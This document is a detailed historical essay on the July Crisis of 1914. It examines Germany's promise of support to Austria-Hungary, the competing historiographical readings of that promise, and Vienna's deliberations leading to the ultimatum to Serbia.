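Berlin also had little reason to expect a quick Serbian defeat. Baron Tucher, the Bavarian envoy in Vienna, warned on 23 July that people there underestimated the difficulties. The Serbian army had fought better than anyone expected in the Balkan Wars, he wrote, and it was well equipped, well trained and fanatically patriotic. He added that if the fighting lasted long, even a Russian government determined to stand aside might be unable to restrain public opinion. Tucher wrote this more than two weeks after Germany's promise, but the Serbian army's record had been public since 1913.

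### Russia's readiness and the Tsar's sympathies

Wilhelm had told Szögyény that Russia was not ready for war, and the officers he consulted thought it would not intervene. Russia had given way over Bosnia in 1909 and had not saved Serbia from Berchtold's ultimatum in 1913. According to Schoen's report of 18 July, Zimmermann believed that bluffing was a favourite device of Russian policy, and that Russians liked to threaten with the sword but did not like to draw it for others when it mattered.

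"Not ready" could mean that Russia would probably lose a war, that it would rather fight later, or that it would not fight whatever happened. Berlin had good evidence that Russia would rather wait, but the war would stay local only if Russia stayed out even when Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia. The example of 1909 was weak evidence that it would, because Russia had then only recently lost a war against Japan and come through a revolution.

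Newer evidence suggested that Russia might not stay out. In the winter of 1913–14 it had objected strongly when a German general, Otto Liman von Sanders, took up a command in Constantinople. Lerchenfeld wrote on 4 June that the affair had shown how little Germany could expect from Russia when one of its central interests was involved, and that Britain had immediately sided with Russia (Dirr). Bethmann had just told him that Russia was more dangerous than France, because Slav enthusiasm might cloud people's judgement there and lead Russia to do something stupid. Yet a month later Bethmann was relying on Russia to stay calm about Serbia.

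Treating Russian threats as bluff also left Russia no easy way to show that it was serious. Lerchenfeld reported at the end of July that Berlin could not tell which Russian and French military measures were bluff and which were real (Dirr).

Mulligan notes that German leaders also hoped the Tsar's solidarity with a fellow monarch would outweigh Russian sympathy for the Slavs. Schoen's informants thought Russia could excuse itself to the Serbs by saying that, like other civilised states, it did not approve of fighting with bombs and revolvers. But this excuse would work only if Russia held the Serbian state responsible for the murder, and even Franz Joseph doubted that anyone could prove the state's responsibility. Russia had also overlooked a regicide in Serbia before, becoming the protector of the new dynasty after Serbian officers murdered their king and queen in 1903.

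### France and Britain as a brake on Russia

Bethmann told Lerchenfeld in June that France did not want war. He also said he knew for certain that the British government had repeatedly told Paris it would not join in a provocative policy or an unprovoked war against Germany. Britain had worked with Germany to contain the Balkan Wars, and in the summer of 1914 its government was preoccupied with the Irish Home Rule crisis. Zimmermann therefore expected France and Britain to urge Russia to keep the peace.

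But the French could dislike war and still be more afraid of losing Russia. France depended on its Russian alliance for protection against Germany, much as Germany depended on Austria-Hungary. Bethmann felt that he could not refuse his ally, so he had little reason to expect the French to refuse theirs. Britain was also unlikely to press Russia hard. In April Bethmann had complained in a private letter, quoted by Jarausch, that London was determined not to alienate France. In early July he was worried about rumours of a naval agreement between Britain and Russia.

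German officials disagreed about what Britain would do if restraint failed. Wilhelm von Stumm, who handled British affairs at the Foreign Office, played down the danger that Britain would intervene and, by a later account, strongly advised Bethmann to act. After the war he said he had been wrong. Schoen's informants expected their "English cousins" to join the enemy side in a war between the two alliances. They thought Britain would fear that a defeated France would sink to the second rank and upset the balance of power. Bethmann had said much the same to Lerchenfeld in June, explaining that Britain always opposed the strongest power on the Continent, which was now Germany.

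### Jagow's letter and Lichnowsky's objections

The idea that German support would itself deter Russia appears most clearly in a private letter Jagow wrote on 18 July to Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. Two days earlier, Lichnowsky had told Bethmann that backing Austria-Hungary's policy was adventurous and that the policy would not get rid of the Greater Serbian movement anyway.

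Jagow argued that Austria-Hungary hardly counted as a full great power any more and that Germany could not stop it from acting against Serbia without weakening it further. He thought that whether the war stayed local would depend first on Russia and then on how far Russia's friends restrained it. The more determined Austria-Hungary was, and the more energetically Germany supported it, the quieter he expected Russia to be. He expected some protest from St Petersburg but believed Russia was not yet ready to strike. He thought it would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany with its numbers. He did not want a preventive war, but he thought Germany should not back down if a fight came.

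Lichnowsky answered on 23 July that keeping a war with Serbia local was a pious wish. He wanted Vienna to make demands that Serbia could accept under pressure from Russia and Britain. This was a practical alternative because it would have used the other powers' influence before the fighting began, when they could yield more easily. But Bethmann thought Lichnowsky trusted the British too much, and by then Vienna's note was ready.

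The Bosnian crisis was a precedent for Jagow's view. Otte (2014), in *The triumph of tactics over strategy*, writes that the promise of 1914 gave Vienna hope of limiting Russia's room to interfere in the same way. But Germany had confronted Russia openly in 1909, whereas the 1914 promise, as Otte notes, stayed well hidden until war was close. Russia therefore could not take the promise into account when it decided how far to support Serbia.

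Humiliating Russia once also made it harder to do so again. Bethmann seems to have understood this later. He wrote in 1915 that Germany's circumstances had forced it into "a policy of utmost risk, a risk that increased with each repetition", and cited the Bosnian crisis as one example.

By July 1914, Russian leaders could decide that abandoning Serbia would be worse than fighting. If they did, their army's lack of readiness, their friends' advice and the threat of Germany might all fail to hold them back, so these three reasons for Russia to stay out were less independent than they looked.

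### How Berlin planned to keep the war local

Schoen's report contains a plan as well as predictions. As soon as Vienna delivered its note, Germany would ask the other great powers to treat the dispute as a matter for Austria-Hungary and Serbia alone. It would argue that all monarchies had an interest in clearing out the "anarchists' nest" in Belgrade. German diplomats would claim that the note had surprised them as much as anyone and point out that Wilhelm was cruising off Norway and that Moltke and Falkenhayn were on leave.

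Officials in Berlin understood that mobilization alone could spread a Balkan war, and they meant to prevent it. Germany would not mobilize, and its military would urge Austria-Hungary not to call up its whole army. The German military was especially worried about the troops in Galicia, the province that bordered Russia, because if they mobilized, Russia would automatically do the same, and then Germany and France would have to follow.

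Officials in Berlin also believed that keeping the war local depended on Vienna's aims. They expected to succeed if Austria-Hungary merely punished Serbia, but thought wider complications were unavoidable if it also demanded territory for itself. They expected that Britain would not let Vienna destroy Serbia. Yet Hoyos had talked in Berlin of dividing Serbia up, and Germany did not make its promise conditional on a more modest aim.

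Under some of the ideas discussed in Berlin, the war would have been local only in the sense that no other great power was fighting. The Austro-Hungarian embassy expected Bulgaria to attack Serbia as well, to recover land it had lost in 1913. Germany had warned the king of Romania that it would side with Bulgaria unless he dropped Serbia. Schoen described possible rewards for Romania, Greece and Montenegro, and Austria-Hungary might take Mount Lovćen from Montenegro. At the beginning of July, Zimmermann himself had warned the Russian ambassador that a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would set Bulgaria against Greece, with consequences nobody could foresee. He was trying to persuade Russia to put pressure on Belgrade and may have exaggerated, but a week later he told Soden he was certain the war could be localized.

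### Better in 1914 than after 1917

German leaders had a second argument in case the war did not stay local. They thought a war with Russia and France was likely sooner or later, and that Germany's chances were getting worse. Russia had begun to enlarge its army by several hundred thousand men and was using French loans to build railways towards the German border. It expected to complete most of this work around 1917.

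Russia's railways threatened the German war plan. Moltke planned to defeat France while the Russian army was still assembling, so the faster Russia could bring its troops to the border, the less time he had in the west. According to Jarausch, Zimmermann received two general staff papers on Russia's railways and growing power the day before he first met Hoyos. Jagow later recorded that Moltke had told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany must wage a preventive war while it still had a reasonable chance of winning.

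The origin of the crisis also mattered, because Germany could be sure that Austria-Hungary would take part in a war that began over Serbia. Austria-Hungary had no duty to join a war against France alone, and Bethmann doubted that it was still able to fight for German interests. His assistant, Kurt Riezler, recorded Bethmann's view that Germany had a chance of winning if it had to fight for Austria-Hungary, rather than Austria-Hungary for Germany.

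This reasoning made the promise seem less dangerous. German leaders thought a local war would bring a triumph in the Balkans, and that even a continental war would be better fought in 1914 than later. This also gave them less reason to test their hope that Russia would stay out, since they had an argument for fighting even if it did not.

But the argument was weak on its most important point, whether Britain would fight. The general staff promised a good chance of winning a war against Russia and France, while Bethmann considered a war that also involved Britain an unacceptable danger. If the Foreign Office was right that Britain would join Germany's enemies, the continental war he was prepared to risk would soon become the war he considered unacceptable. He told Wilhelm on 23 July that Britain was unlikely to enter immediately, which left open whether it would enter later.

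It was also not certain that war had to come. In June, only a month before the promise, Bethmann had argued against a preventive war. When Lerchenfeld suggested to him that the right moment had already passed, Bethmann agreed, saying that Germany's best chance had been in 1905. He added that Wilhelm had not waged such a war and never would. Bethmann also foresaw dangers that were no smaller by July: armies of millions would not finish as quickly as in 1870, it would be hard to feed the population, and a world war could topple several thrones.

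### The dispute over the Riezler diary

Historians know about Bethmann's private reasoning mainly from the diary of Riezler, a young writer on world politics who had worked closely with the chancellor for several years and went with him to his country estate after the talks at Potsdam. Entries dated from 7 July describe Bethmann's fear of Russia, which "grows and grows", and the old dilemma that Austria-Hungary would blame Germany whether Germany encouraged it or held it back. According to the diary, Bethmann said that an attack on Serbia could lead to world war, but he also hoped that if Russia or France shrank from fighting, Germany could split the Entente of France, Russia and Britain. A week later, Bethmann called the action "a leap in the dark".

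Riezler's daughter let Jarausch use the diary before Karl Dietrich Erdmann published an edition in 1972. In 1983 the historian Bernd Sösemann questioned the entries for July and August 1914, which were written on loose sheets and differed in style from the later entries, which Riezler wrote in notebooks. Sösemann suspected that Riezler had rewritten them afterwards, perhaps when he knew how the crisis had ended. Erdmann defended them as genuine. Few historians think Riezler invented them outright, but many no longer treat them as a plain record made on the day. Historians cannot check them against Bethmann's own papers, which were lost at his estate in 1945.

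Other sources support several points in the diary. On 15 July Bethmann wrote to the governor of Alsace-Lorraine that the Franco-Russian alliance would be weakened if France kept quiet and also urged peace on St Petersburg. This matches Riezler's account of Bethmann's hopes for splitting the Entente. The general staff papers, Jagow's letter and Bethmann's talk with Lerchenfeld confirm the fear of Russia. The vice-chancellor, Clemens von Delbrück, recalled in his memoirs that Bethmann told him on 9 July about Vienna's planned ultimatum. Delbrück said it meant war, and Bethmann replied that he thought any serious consequences could be localized.

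The diary is the main evidence for Bethmann's gloomiest remarks from those July evenings, including the one about world war. A later revision could have made him sound more far-sighted and troubled than he was. Even if Riezler wrote every word on the date he gave, his first entry comes a day after the promise, so it may record the reasons Bethmann had on 6 July or reasons he thought of on the way home. Jarausch himself says that the official documents contain no clue to why Bethmann abandoned his earlier restraint.

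### Three readings of the promise

Fritz Fischer reopened the debate about German intentions in 1961 with *Griff nach der Weltmacht*, published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. He argued that German leaders wanted the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and knowingly risked a war with Russia and France. In a later book, *War of Illusions*, he claimed that they had been preparing for a general war since December 1912. Röhl and other historians have developed this view, in which the blank cheque was a deliberate step towards a general war.

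Evidence that German leaders considered a preventive war dates from 8 December 1912, when Wilhelm met his military and naval leaders without Bethmann. Moltke called for war, the sooner the better, and Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half, which would have ended in the summer of 1914. Moltke was still calling for a preventive war that spring. Rauchensteiner writes in *The First World War* that, in the days around the blank cheque, Wilhelm asked whether German industry could survive a large war on several fronts and was told clearly that it could. In a 1918 conversation, Bethmann admitted that it had been, in a certain sense, a preventive war. He said the generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years.

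Moltke wanted war, but he was away from Berlin when Wilhelm and Bethmann gave the promise, so his wish does not explain it. Admiral Müller, whose diary describes the 1912 meeting, thought it had achieved almost nothing. A government that only risks a large war also has good reason to ask whether its industry could survive one. The passages that Eisner cut from Schoen's report are even harder to reconcile with a plan for general war, because Berlin would have had no reason to keep Austria-Hungary from mobilizing in Galicia if it had wanted Russia to fight. Jarausch also stresses that Germany had made no diplomatic preparations for a war against Russia, France and Britain. These objections weaken Fischer's first version, in which German leaders accepted the risk of a wider war, much less than his second.

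Jarausch argues that Bethmann took a calculated risk, preferring a local war, or a diplomatic victory if Vienna could get one, and willing to gamble on a continental war but not a world war. In 1966, Andreas Hillgruber had already linked the chancellor's policy to Riezler's theories about risk. Bethmann's letter of 15 July is probably the best evidence for this reading, because he wrote it during the crisis and described a gain that depended on France staying out. The Bavarian reports also support it, since Schoen found officials who accepted the risk of war with Russia but also had a plan for avoiding that war.

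"Calculated" may be too generous a word. Bethmann did not find out how long Austria-Hungary would need, how it would fight Serbia or what it wanted afterwards, although his hopes depended on all three. The officials around him disagreed about Britain. Riezler had written about the theory of international politics before the war, and if he revised his diary entries, he might well have made the chancellor's thinking neater than it was at the time.

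Other historians emphasise haste and misjudgement. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2013), Christopher Clark argues that Wilhelm and Bethmann thought Russia was unlikely to intervene and that, if it did, this would show it wanted war. Mulligan says the promise was meant mainly to secure a political or military triumph in the Balkans. But he also writes that Bethmann took the risk of a general war into account and thought such a war better in 1914 than some years later. He differs from Jarausch mainly in that he does not think Bethmann considered a general war probable on 5 July. Otte focuses largely on how the promise helped Vienna, by giving Berchtold a chance of keeping the other powers out and German cover on the Galician frontier if that failed.

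The short, informal talks at Potsdam fit this reading well, as do Plessen's note that the Russians would not intervene and Falkenhayn's letter doubting that the Austrians were serious. The holidays that followed are weaker evidence, because Zimmermann was already using them by 9 July to reassure foreign diplomats, and Schoen's report shows that Berlin planned to use them again. Haste cannot be the whole explanation, because Wilhelm had seen the danger of a wider war before he promised support. He and Bethmann had considered such a war, though they may have thought it unlikely.

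The three readings are easier to reconcile if they apply to different men. Jarausch himself calls the decision a compromise between people with conflicting views. Moltke wanted a preventive war but had no part in the talks. Wilhelm gave his word within hours, angry at the murder and believing that Russia would hesitate, so haste best explains his conduct. Bethmann had a night to think before he confirmed the promise. He hoped for a local war and thought he had a fair chance of getting one, but he was prepared to fight Russia and France if he was wrong.

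## How Vienna used the promise, 7 to 23 July

Hoyos was back in Vienna by 7 July, when Berchtold convened the joint ministers, who handled the affairs shared by the two halves of the monarchy. Officially they met to discuss conditions in Bosnia. Komjáthy, who edited the minutes (*Protokoll des zu Wien am 7. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*), thinks Berchtold deliberately chose a day when Szögyény's telegrams from Berlin had already arrived.

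### The council of 7 July

Berchtold soon turned the discussion from Bosnia to Serbia. He asked whether the moment had come to use force to make Serbia permanently harmless, and he told his colleagues that Wilhelm and Bethmann had promised Germany's unconditional support if this led to war with Serbia. He knew that such a war could also lead to war with Russia, but he argued that Russia was patiently uniting the Balkan states, including Romania, to use them against the monarchy later, so Austria-Hungary's position would only get worse.

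Three ministers supported him. Count Karl Stürgkh, prime minister of the Austrian half, thought the monarchy would lose its South Slav provinces if it did nothing. Leon von Biliński, the joint finance minister, who administered Bosnia, said that Serbs understood only force and that the ultimatum of October 1913 had merely increased hatred there. Alexander von Krobatin, the minister of war, wanted to fight now because the balance of forces would shift against the monarchy. He would have preferred to mobilize at once, as secretly as possible, and present demands to Serbia only afterwards.

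Tisza alone objected. He would never agree to a surprise attack, and he regretted that Hoyos had discussed one in Berlin. He wanted Vienna to make demands that were hard but possible to meet, and to send an ultimatum only if Serbia rejected them. If Serbia gave in, the monarchy would have a brilliant diplomatic success. If it refused, he would support a war, but only to make Serbia smaller. He thought Russia would fight to the death before it let Austria-Hungary destroy Serbia, and as Hungarian prime minister he could not let the monarchy annex any Serbian land. He also feared a Romanian attack on Transylvania, a part of Hungary with a large Romanian population. He thought time might help, because Bulgaria could join the Triple Alliance or trouble in Asia could distract Russia.

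Tisza also said that it was not for Germany to judge whether Austria-Hungary should attack Serbia. Stürgkh agreed in principle but used German support as an argument against him. He said that Germany had promised unreserved loyalty and suggested that Vienna act at once, and that Tisza should give this some weight. He warned that if Vienna hesitated and looked weak, it could not be so sure of the same support later. Biliński said he had never doubted Germany, and recalled that Tschirschky had given him the firmest assurances in November 1912. But Germany had backed down that December, so his example supported Stürgkh's worry more than his own confidence.

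By the end of the 7 July meeting, everyone wanted a quick decision, and the ministers were prepared to accept Tisza's condition that Austria-Hungary mobilize only after Serbia had rejected concrete demands and received an ultimatum. But everyone except Tisza thought a purely diplomatic success would be worthless, even if it humiliated Serbia. They wanted demands so far-reaching that Serbia could be expected to refuse them, opening the way to a "radical solution" by military force. *Bloody Sundays*, a chapter of Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, says all the participants agreed on this, but the minutes expressly exclude Tisza.

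Tisza then conceded that the demands could be very hard, as long as they did not make it obvious that Vienna meant them to be unacceptable. He asked to see the note before it went out and hinted that he would resign if his colleagues ignored his views. Berchtold remarked that even Tisza's approach would very probably lead to war.

Hoyos took the minutes, and Berchtold heavily corrected his draft, crossing out the individual demands the ministers had discussed. Franz Joseph signed the final version only on 16 August, after the war had begun. Berchtold had no obvious reason to make himself look keener on war than he had been, so he probably did not add the plan for an unacceptable note later.

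Berchtold and his officials wanted a war with Serbia before Germany promised its support. Biliński later told a journalist that the decision had been made between 1 and 3 July, before Hoyos left for Berlin, although Rauchensteiner allows that Biliński may have been wrong about the exact date. Otte writes in *The triumph of tactics over strategy* that the promise guaranteed that Vienna would settle its quarrel with Serbia by military means and made diplomacy its least favoured option. Both accounts can be right, because Vienna needed German backing and Hungarian consent to start the war. The promise provided the backing and helped Berchtold and his officials get the consent.

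### Why Tisza gave way

Tisza put his views in a letter, which Berchtold read to Franz Joseph at Bad Ischl, the emperor's summer residence, on 9 July. He still wanted Vienna to declare that it would neither destroy nor annex Serbia, so that Russia could stay out and Britain would be sympathetic. But he also proposed giving Serbia's recent conquests to Bulgaria, Greece and Albania and making Serbia pay for the war, which would keep the country under control for a long time. Rauchensteiner observes that this plan was essentially what Tisza had rebuked Hoyos for telling the Germans.

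On 14 July Tisza called on Tschirschky and said he had always advised prudence but was now fully convinced that war was necessary (Tschirschky's telegram, in *Primary Documents*). The ambassador also reported that the Serbian press and Serbian diplomats were insufferably arrogant. Their conduct had probably influenced Tisza, who had said on 7 July that the attitude of the Serbian press had already changed the situation.

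German pressure also mattered. The historians Norman Stone and F. R. Bridge, whom Rauchensteiner follows on this point, see the Hoyos mission as a key factor in Tisza's change of mind. On 8 July Franz von Haymerle, a diplomat at the Austro-Hungarian embassy in Berlin, wrote to Hoyos that the German Foreign Office was pressing for action. He thought the Germans would probably abandon Vienna "as a hopeless case" if it did nothing. He was relying on Count Forgách, a senior official in Berchtold's ministry, to win over both Berchtold and Tisza. Berchtold likewise warned Franz Joseph that a feeble approach could discredit the monarchy in Germany.

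Vienna's use of the promise differed from ordinary moral hazard. Tisza understood how large the risk was, and on 7 July he called a European war a terrible calamity. His colleagues told him that the monarchy might lose its only strong ally if it turned down Germany's offer. A firm promise should have reduced Vienna's fear of abandonment, but that fear became a reason to use the promise quickly.

Tisza's colleagues had also compromised by agreeing to make demands first. But his consent still depended on a promise about Serbian territory, which the ministers did not settle until they met again.

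### The council of 19 July

The ministers agreed on the final text of the note before the formal session of 19 July began. Tisza then asked for a unanimous resolution that the monarchy had no plans of conquest and would annex no part of Serbia, apart from small border corrections for military reasons. He said the Hungarian government's consent to the whole action depended on it. According to *Protokoll des zu Wien am 19. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*, he expected Russia to resist to the utmost if Vienna insisted on destroying Serbia completely. He also thought an early declaration of this to the other powers would be one of Vienna's strongest assets. Komjáthy adds that Tisza also feared, though he did not mention it, that many more Slav subjects would threaten Hungary's position in the dual state and Magyar dominance within Hungary.

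Berchtold preferred to shrink Serbia by giving as much of its land as possible to Bulgaria, Greece, Albania and perhaps Romania, but he wanted to keep the option of annexation because he thought conditions at the end of the war might make some of it unavoidable. Tisza would not accept this reservation. Stürgkh pointed out that Austria-Hungary could still make Serbia dependent by deposing its dynasty and imposing a military convention. Krobatin wanted to keep a permanent bridgehead across the river Sava.

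The ministers resolved to tell the other powers as soon as the war began that Austria-Hungary was not fighting for conquest and did not intend to incorporate Serbia. But they left themselves free to correct the border, give Serbian land to other states and temporarily occupy parts of the country.

The resolution did little to reassure Russia, which cared about Serbia's survival as well as who took its land. According to the full text of Schoen's report of 18 July, printed by Dirr, officials in Berlin expected that Russia could stay out of the war, especially as long as Austria-Hungary did not threaten Serbia's national independence. The next day, Stürgkh proposed ending that independence in practice, and nobody at the council objected. Vienna was not bound by any agreed aims, so it could adopt a plan that undermined Berlin's main hope of keeping Russia out.

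### Why the note took so long

Berlin had counted on speed, but almost four weeks passed between the murder and the note. Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, was responsible for the first week of delay after the promise. Until 14 July, Berchtold could not send the kind of note the other ministers wanted without risking Tisza's resignation.

The inquiry into the murder took some time too. From 4 July a group of officials in Berchtold's ministry, later nicknamed the "war factory", collected evidence against Serbia. According to Rauchensteiner, Berchtold hoped that proof of Serbian guilt would stop the other powers from calling Austria-Hungary's response excessive. Friedrich von Wiesner, a lawyer in the ministry, went to Sarajevo on 10 July and telegraphed his findings on 13 July. He had found nothing to prove, or even suggest, that the Serbian government knew of the plot. But he thought it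 could hardly be disputed that the plotters had decided on the murder in Belgrade and prepared it with help from Serbian officials, and that their bombs came from a Serbian army depot.

Vienna waited for proof against the Serbian government and did not get it. Rauchensteiner doubts that better evidence would have helped much. The ministry had lost credibility a few years earlier by relying on forged Serbian documents, and many foreign diplomats were unwilling to believe its accusations. Vienna also steadily lost the sympathy its case was meant to win while it was still preparing that case.

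The harvest was another difficulty, because the army let many soldiers go home to help with it. According to the magazine Mental Floss, Conrad found that a large part of his troops would be away until late July. If he recalled them, other governments would notice and might start preparing too, so Vienna let them stay and stopped granting new harvest leave. The Serbian minister in Vienna noticed anyway that unusually many soldiers were on leave, while reservists from the June manoeuvres had to stay with their units (his report is in the World War I Document Archive). Krobatin had told the council on 7 July that the Russian units on the border were also short of men because of the harvest, a small advantage that Austria-Hungary gave up by waiting.

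The French president, Raymond Poincaré, and his prime minister, René Viviani, were to visit St Petersburg from 20 to 23 July. On 14 July the Austro-Hungarian leaders agreed to wait until they had left before delivering the note. Mental Floss calls the 14 July meeting a second crown council, but the joint ministers met formally only on 7 and 19 July. Tschirschky reported to Berlin that Vienna did not want the French and Russian leaders to decide on a response together, in high spirits over champagne. Vienna first planned to deliver the note on 25 July, but on the 19th Berchtold persuaded the ministers to move it to the 23rd, because people in Berlin were growing nervous and news of the plan had leaked to Rome.

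Waiting for Poincaré to leave made sense only if Vienna could keep its plan secret, but the plan leaked. The Russians had broken the Austro-Hungarian diplomatic code. On 16 July the Italian ambassador in St Petersburg let slip that Vienna was planning to move against Serbia and expected Russia to do no more than protest. The same day, the British ambassador in Vienna reported the plan to London, having learned of it from Count Lützow, a retired Austro-Hungarian ambassador. During the visit Poincaré warned Szápáry, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, that Serbia had warm friends in Russia and that Russia had an ally in France. According to paulham's *A diabolically zealous enterprise*, Poincaré also told the Tsar he expected a dramatic move by Austria-Hungary. France and Russia could therefore discuss the crisis face to face, which Vienna had waited to prevent.

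Cost also kept Vienna from preparing its army in the meantime. On 16 July Forgách told the newspaper editor Moriz Benedikt that it would have been better to start at once. But Austria-Hungary had mobilized twice in recent years without fighting, at a cost of many hundreds of millions each time. Forgách said the country could not afford to do this a third time and disappoint the army again. The army would therefore begin to mobilize only when war was certain.

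### The army's timetable

On the afternoon of 7 July the ministers asked Conrad whether he could mobilize against Serbia first and against Russia later if necessary. Conrad asked Hoyos to leave his answers out of the minutes. According to Rauchensteiner, Conrad said he could, provided Vienna ordered full mobilization no later than the fifth day of the deployment against Serbia.

Under the plan of 19 July, Serbia's deadline would expire on Saturday 25 July, and the mobilization order could go out that night. The general staff wanted fourteen more days to be fully ready to fight, which meant about 9 August. General Höfer, standing in for Conrad, who was on leave, feared that three weeks might pass between the order and the decisive battles. By that estimate, Austria-Hungary would not defeat Serbia before mid-August, seven weeks after the murder.

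Austria-Hungary's plan of attack also prevented the quick fait accompli that Berlin was hoping for. Belgrade lay on Serbia's northern border and looked easy to seize, but the main force was to invade from Bosnia in the west, through wooded hills and gorges. It would reach the capital only after taking large parts of the country.

Conrad's fifth-day limit created a further risk for Germany. Around the end of July, more than a week before its army could attack Serbia, Vienna would have to decide whether it also needed to mobilize against Russia. If Russia acted after that date, many of the troops meant to hold it back would already be on their way south. Their absence would be a serious problem for Germany because most of its own army would be fighting France.

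### What Berlin knew about the ultimatum

The Germans learned what was in the note before it was finished. Tschirschky had talked to Berchtold about the meeting at Ischl, and on 10 July he telegraphed that Vienna would probably give Serbia 48 hours to answer. Berchtold was thinking of demanding an Austro-Hungarian agency in Belgrade to watch the Greater Serbian movement, the dissolution of hostile societies and the dismissal of some officers. He would find it "very disagreeable" if Serbia accepted everything, and he was considering demands it could not possibly accept. According to Tschirschky, in *Germany and the Ultimatum*, Berchtold was also eager to know what Berlin thought the demands should be.

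Berchtold had given Germany a chance to influence the note without breaking its promise to leave the decision to Vienna. Wilhelm, however, wrote on the telegram that the Austrians had had enough time for this. He wanted them to order Serbia out of the Sanjak, a strip of land between Serbia and Montenegro that Austria-Hungary had once garrisoned, and added that this would cause a row. At the end he copied out a remark by Frederick the Great, who opposed councils of war because he thought the more timid side always won in them.

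Wilhelm's reaction to the news of 14 July was similar. Tschirschky reported that the note would be practically impossible for Serbia to accept, and Wilhelm underlined the sentence twice. He wrote "What a pity!" beside the decision to wait for Poincaré's departure (*Primary Documents*).

By 18 July Zimmermann could tell Schoen the main demands: a proclamation by the Serbian king against the Greater Serbian movement, an inquiry in which an Austrian official took part, and measures against everyone involved in the movement. Schoen thought Serbia obviously could not accept these demands and keep its dignity as an independent state, so war would follow. Yet officials in Berlin regretted only the delay, because they worried that Serbia might use the time to offer satisfaction on its own, perhaps under Russian and French pressure (Dirr). They hoped to keep the war local but saw a peaceful settlement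 as a risk to the plan.

Zimmermann also had the impression that Vienna's anxious, indecisive officials had not expected such unconditional support and found it almost unpleasant that Germany had not urged caution. If he was right, some people in Vienna might have welcomed a warning. Zimmermann saw their mood as a sign of weakness and compared Austria-Hungary to the "sick man of Europe", a phrase once used for Turkey.

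Germany repeatedly pressed Vienna to act quickly. Tschirschky, whom Wilhelm had rebuked for his caution, spoke to Berchtold before the council of 7 July and now argued for acting at once. Over the following weeks he kept bringing messages from Berlin that called for war as soon as possible. Rauchensteiner also writes that Berlin proposed harsher terms when Berchtold worried that Serbia might accept. Wilhelm likewise favoured harsh terms in his note about the Sanjak, but Berchtold had been considering impossible demands before Wilhelm wrote it, and the council had wanted them since 7 July.

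The Germans encouraged a plan that Vienna had made itself. Leopold von Andrian-Werburg, an Austro-Hungarian diplomat who knew about the discussions in Berchtold's ministry, wrote in December 1918, "We began the war, not the Germans." Wank calls this a more direct confession than Hoyos's. Andrian-Werburg's statement is more credible because he wrote it after the monarchy had collapsed, when he could easily have blamed Berlin.

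Berlin received the final text of the ultimatum on 22 July, the day before delivery. Vienna may have held it back partly because the news that had reached Rome came from Berlin. German officials agreed to the text and corrected only the delivery time. The French party would leave Kronstadt, the naval port near St Petersburg, about an hour too late for the planned 5 p.m. delivery, so Berchtold moved it to 6 p.m. (*The First World War*). If Vienna could still change the hour, Germany could also have asked for a postponement or a longer deadline.

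Bethmann had said that Vienna must judge for itself what to do about Serbia, and German officials worried more that Vienna would lose its nerve than that it would go too far. They also planned to claim that the note had surprised them, which would have been harder if they had helped to write it.

### The ten demands

Baron Giesl, the Austro-Hungarian envoy, handed over the note in Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July. Prime minister Nikola Pašić was away campaigning, so Laza Paču received it for him. The Serbian online library Пројекат Растко has an English text, *The Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia*. Vienna began by recalling that in March 1909 Serbia had promised to live on friendly terms with Austria-Hungary, and accused it of having tolerated a movement to break up the monarchy ever since. The Serbian government was to condemn this movement on the front page of its official journal and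 regret that Serbian officers and officials had taken part. The king was to repeat the declaration to his army. Serbia also had to promise to:

1. suppress publications that stirred up hatred of the monarchy;
2. dissolve the nationalist society Narodna Odbrana and similar groups;
3. remove hostile propaganda from its schools;
4. dismiss officers and officials guilty of such propaganda, whose names Vienna would supply later;
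5. let Austro-Hungarian officials help to suppress the subversive movement inside Serbia;
6. open a judicial inquiry into the plot, with Austro-Hungarian officials taking part;
7. arrest Major Tankosić and Milan Ciganović, who had helped the murderers;
8. stop the smuggling of weapons across the border and punish the guards who had let the murderers through;
9. explain hostile remarks that senior Serbian officials had made since the murder;
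10. report without delay that it had carried out these measures.

Vienna wanted an answer by 6 p.m. on Saturday 25 July.

Demands 5 and 6 would both have brought Austro-Hungarian officials into Serbia. Demand 6 concerned only the plot of 28 June. Baron Musulin, who wrote the note, added it after Forgách found the first draft too mild. Rauchensteiner says that Vienna wanted its officials to join the investigation, not Serbian court proceedings. This is hard to see in the Пројекат Растко translation, which has "the proceedings" where Rauchensteiner's version has "the inquiries".

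Demand 5 was much wider. It covered the whole movement against the monarchy and did not specify what the officials could do, how many would come or when they would leave. It may have come from Berchtold's earlier idea of an agency in Belgrade. Zimmermann's list of 18 July included Austrian participation in the inquiry but nothing as broad as demand 5.

### Did Vienna want Serbia to refuse?

The best evidence that Vienna wanted Serbia to reject the note comes from before the note was finished. At the council on 7 July, every minister but Tisza asked for demands that Serbia would foreseeably reject. Berchtold told Tschirschky that he would dislike full acceptance. After the council, Giesl received a short instruction: "However the Serbs react, you must break off relations and leave the country" (Rauchensteiner). The written orders he received with the note were slightly less absolute, since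 he was to leave only if Serbia did not accept everything unconditionally. On 19 July, the ministers had already planned what to say to the other powers when the war began.

Forgách sounded more open to peace on 16 July, when he told the newspaper editor Benedikt that war was not inevitable and that Serbia might agree to everything, although the terms would be harsh. But Vienna was trying to look calm at the time. Two days earlier Tschirschky had told Berlin that the note would be practically impossible to accept, and Berchtold had more reason to be frank with his ally than Forgách had with the press.

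Vienna had a case for many of its demands. Its investigators had good evidence that Tankosić and Ciganović had armed the murderers, and Serbia had arrested neither man before the note arrived. Rauchensteiner argues that several members of the Serbian government, including Pašić, knew something of what was going on. Even demand 6 had a precedent in 1868, when Austria-Hungary let Serbian officials make inquiries on its territory after the murder of Prince Mihailo of Serbia. Vienna could reasonably doubt that Serbia would investigate its own officers properly.

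Other demands are harder to defend. Serbia had to agree to dismiss officers before it knew their names. Vienna also focused on Narodna Odbrana, whereas Rauchensteiner says a different secret society, Unification or Death, prepared the murder. That society had links to the head of Serbian military intelligence. Accepting the demands might have endangered Serbia's leaders, since the French envoy in Belgrade thought the king would be murdered if his government gave in completely. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, said he had never seen one state send another independent state "a document of so formidable a character" (*Primary Documents*).

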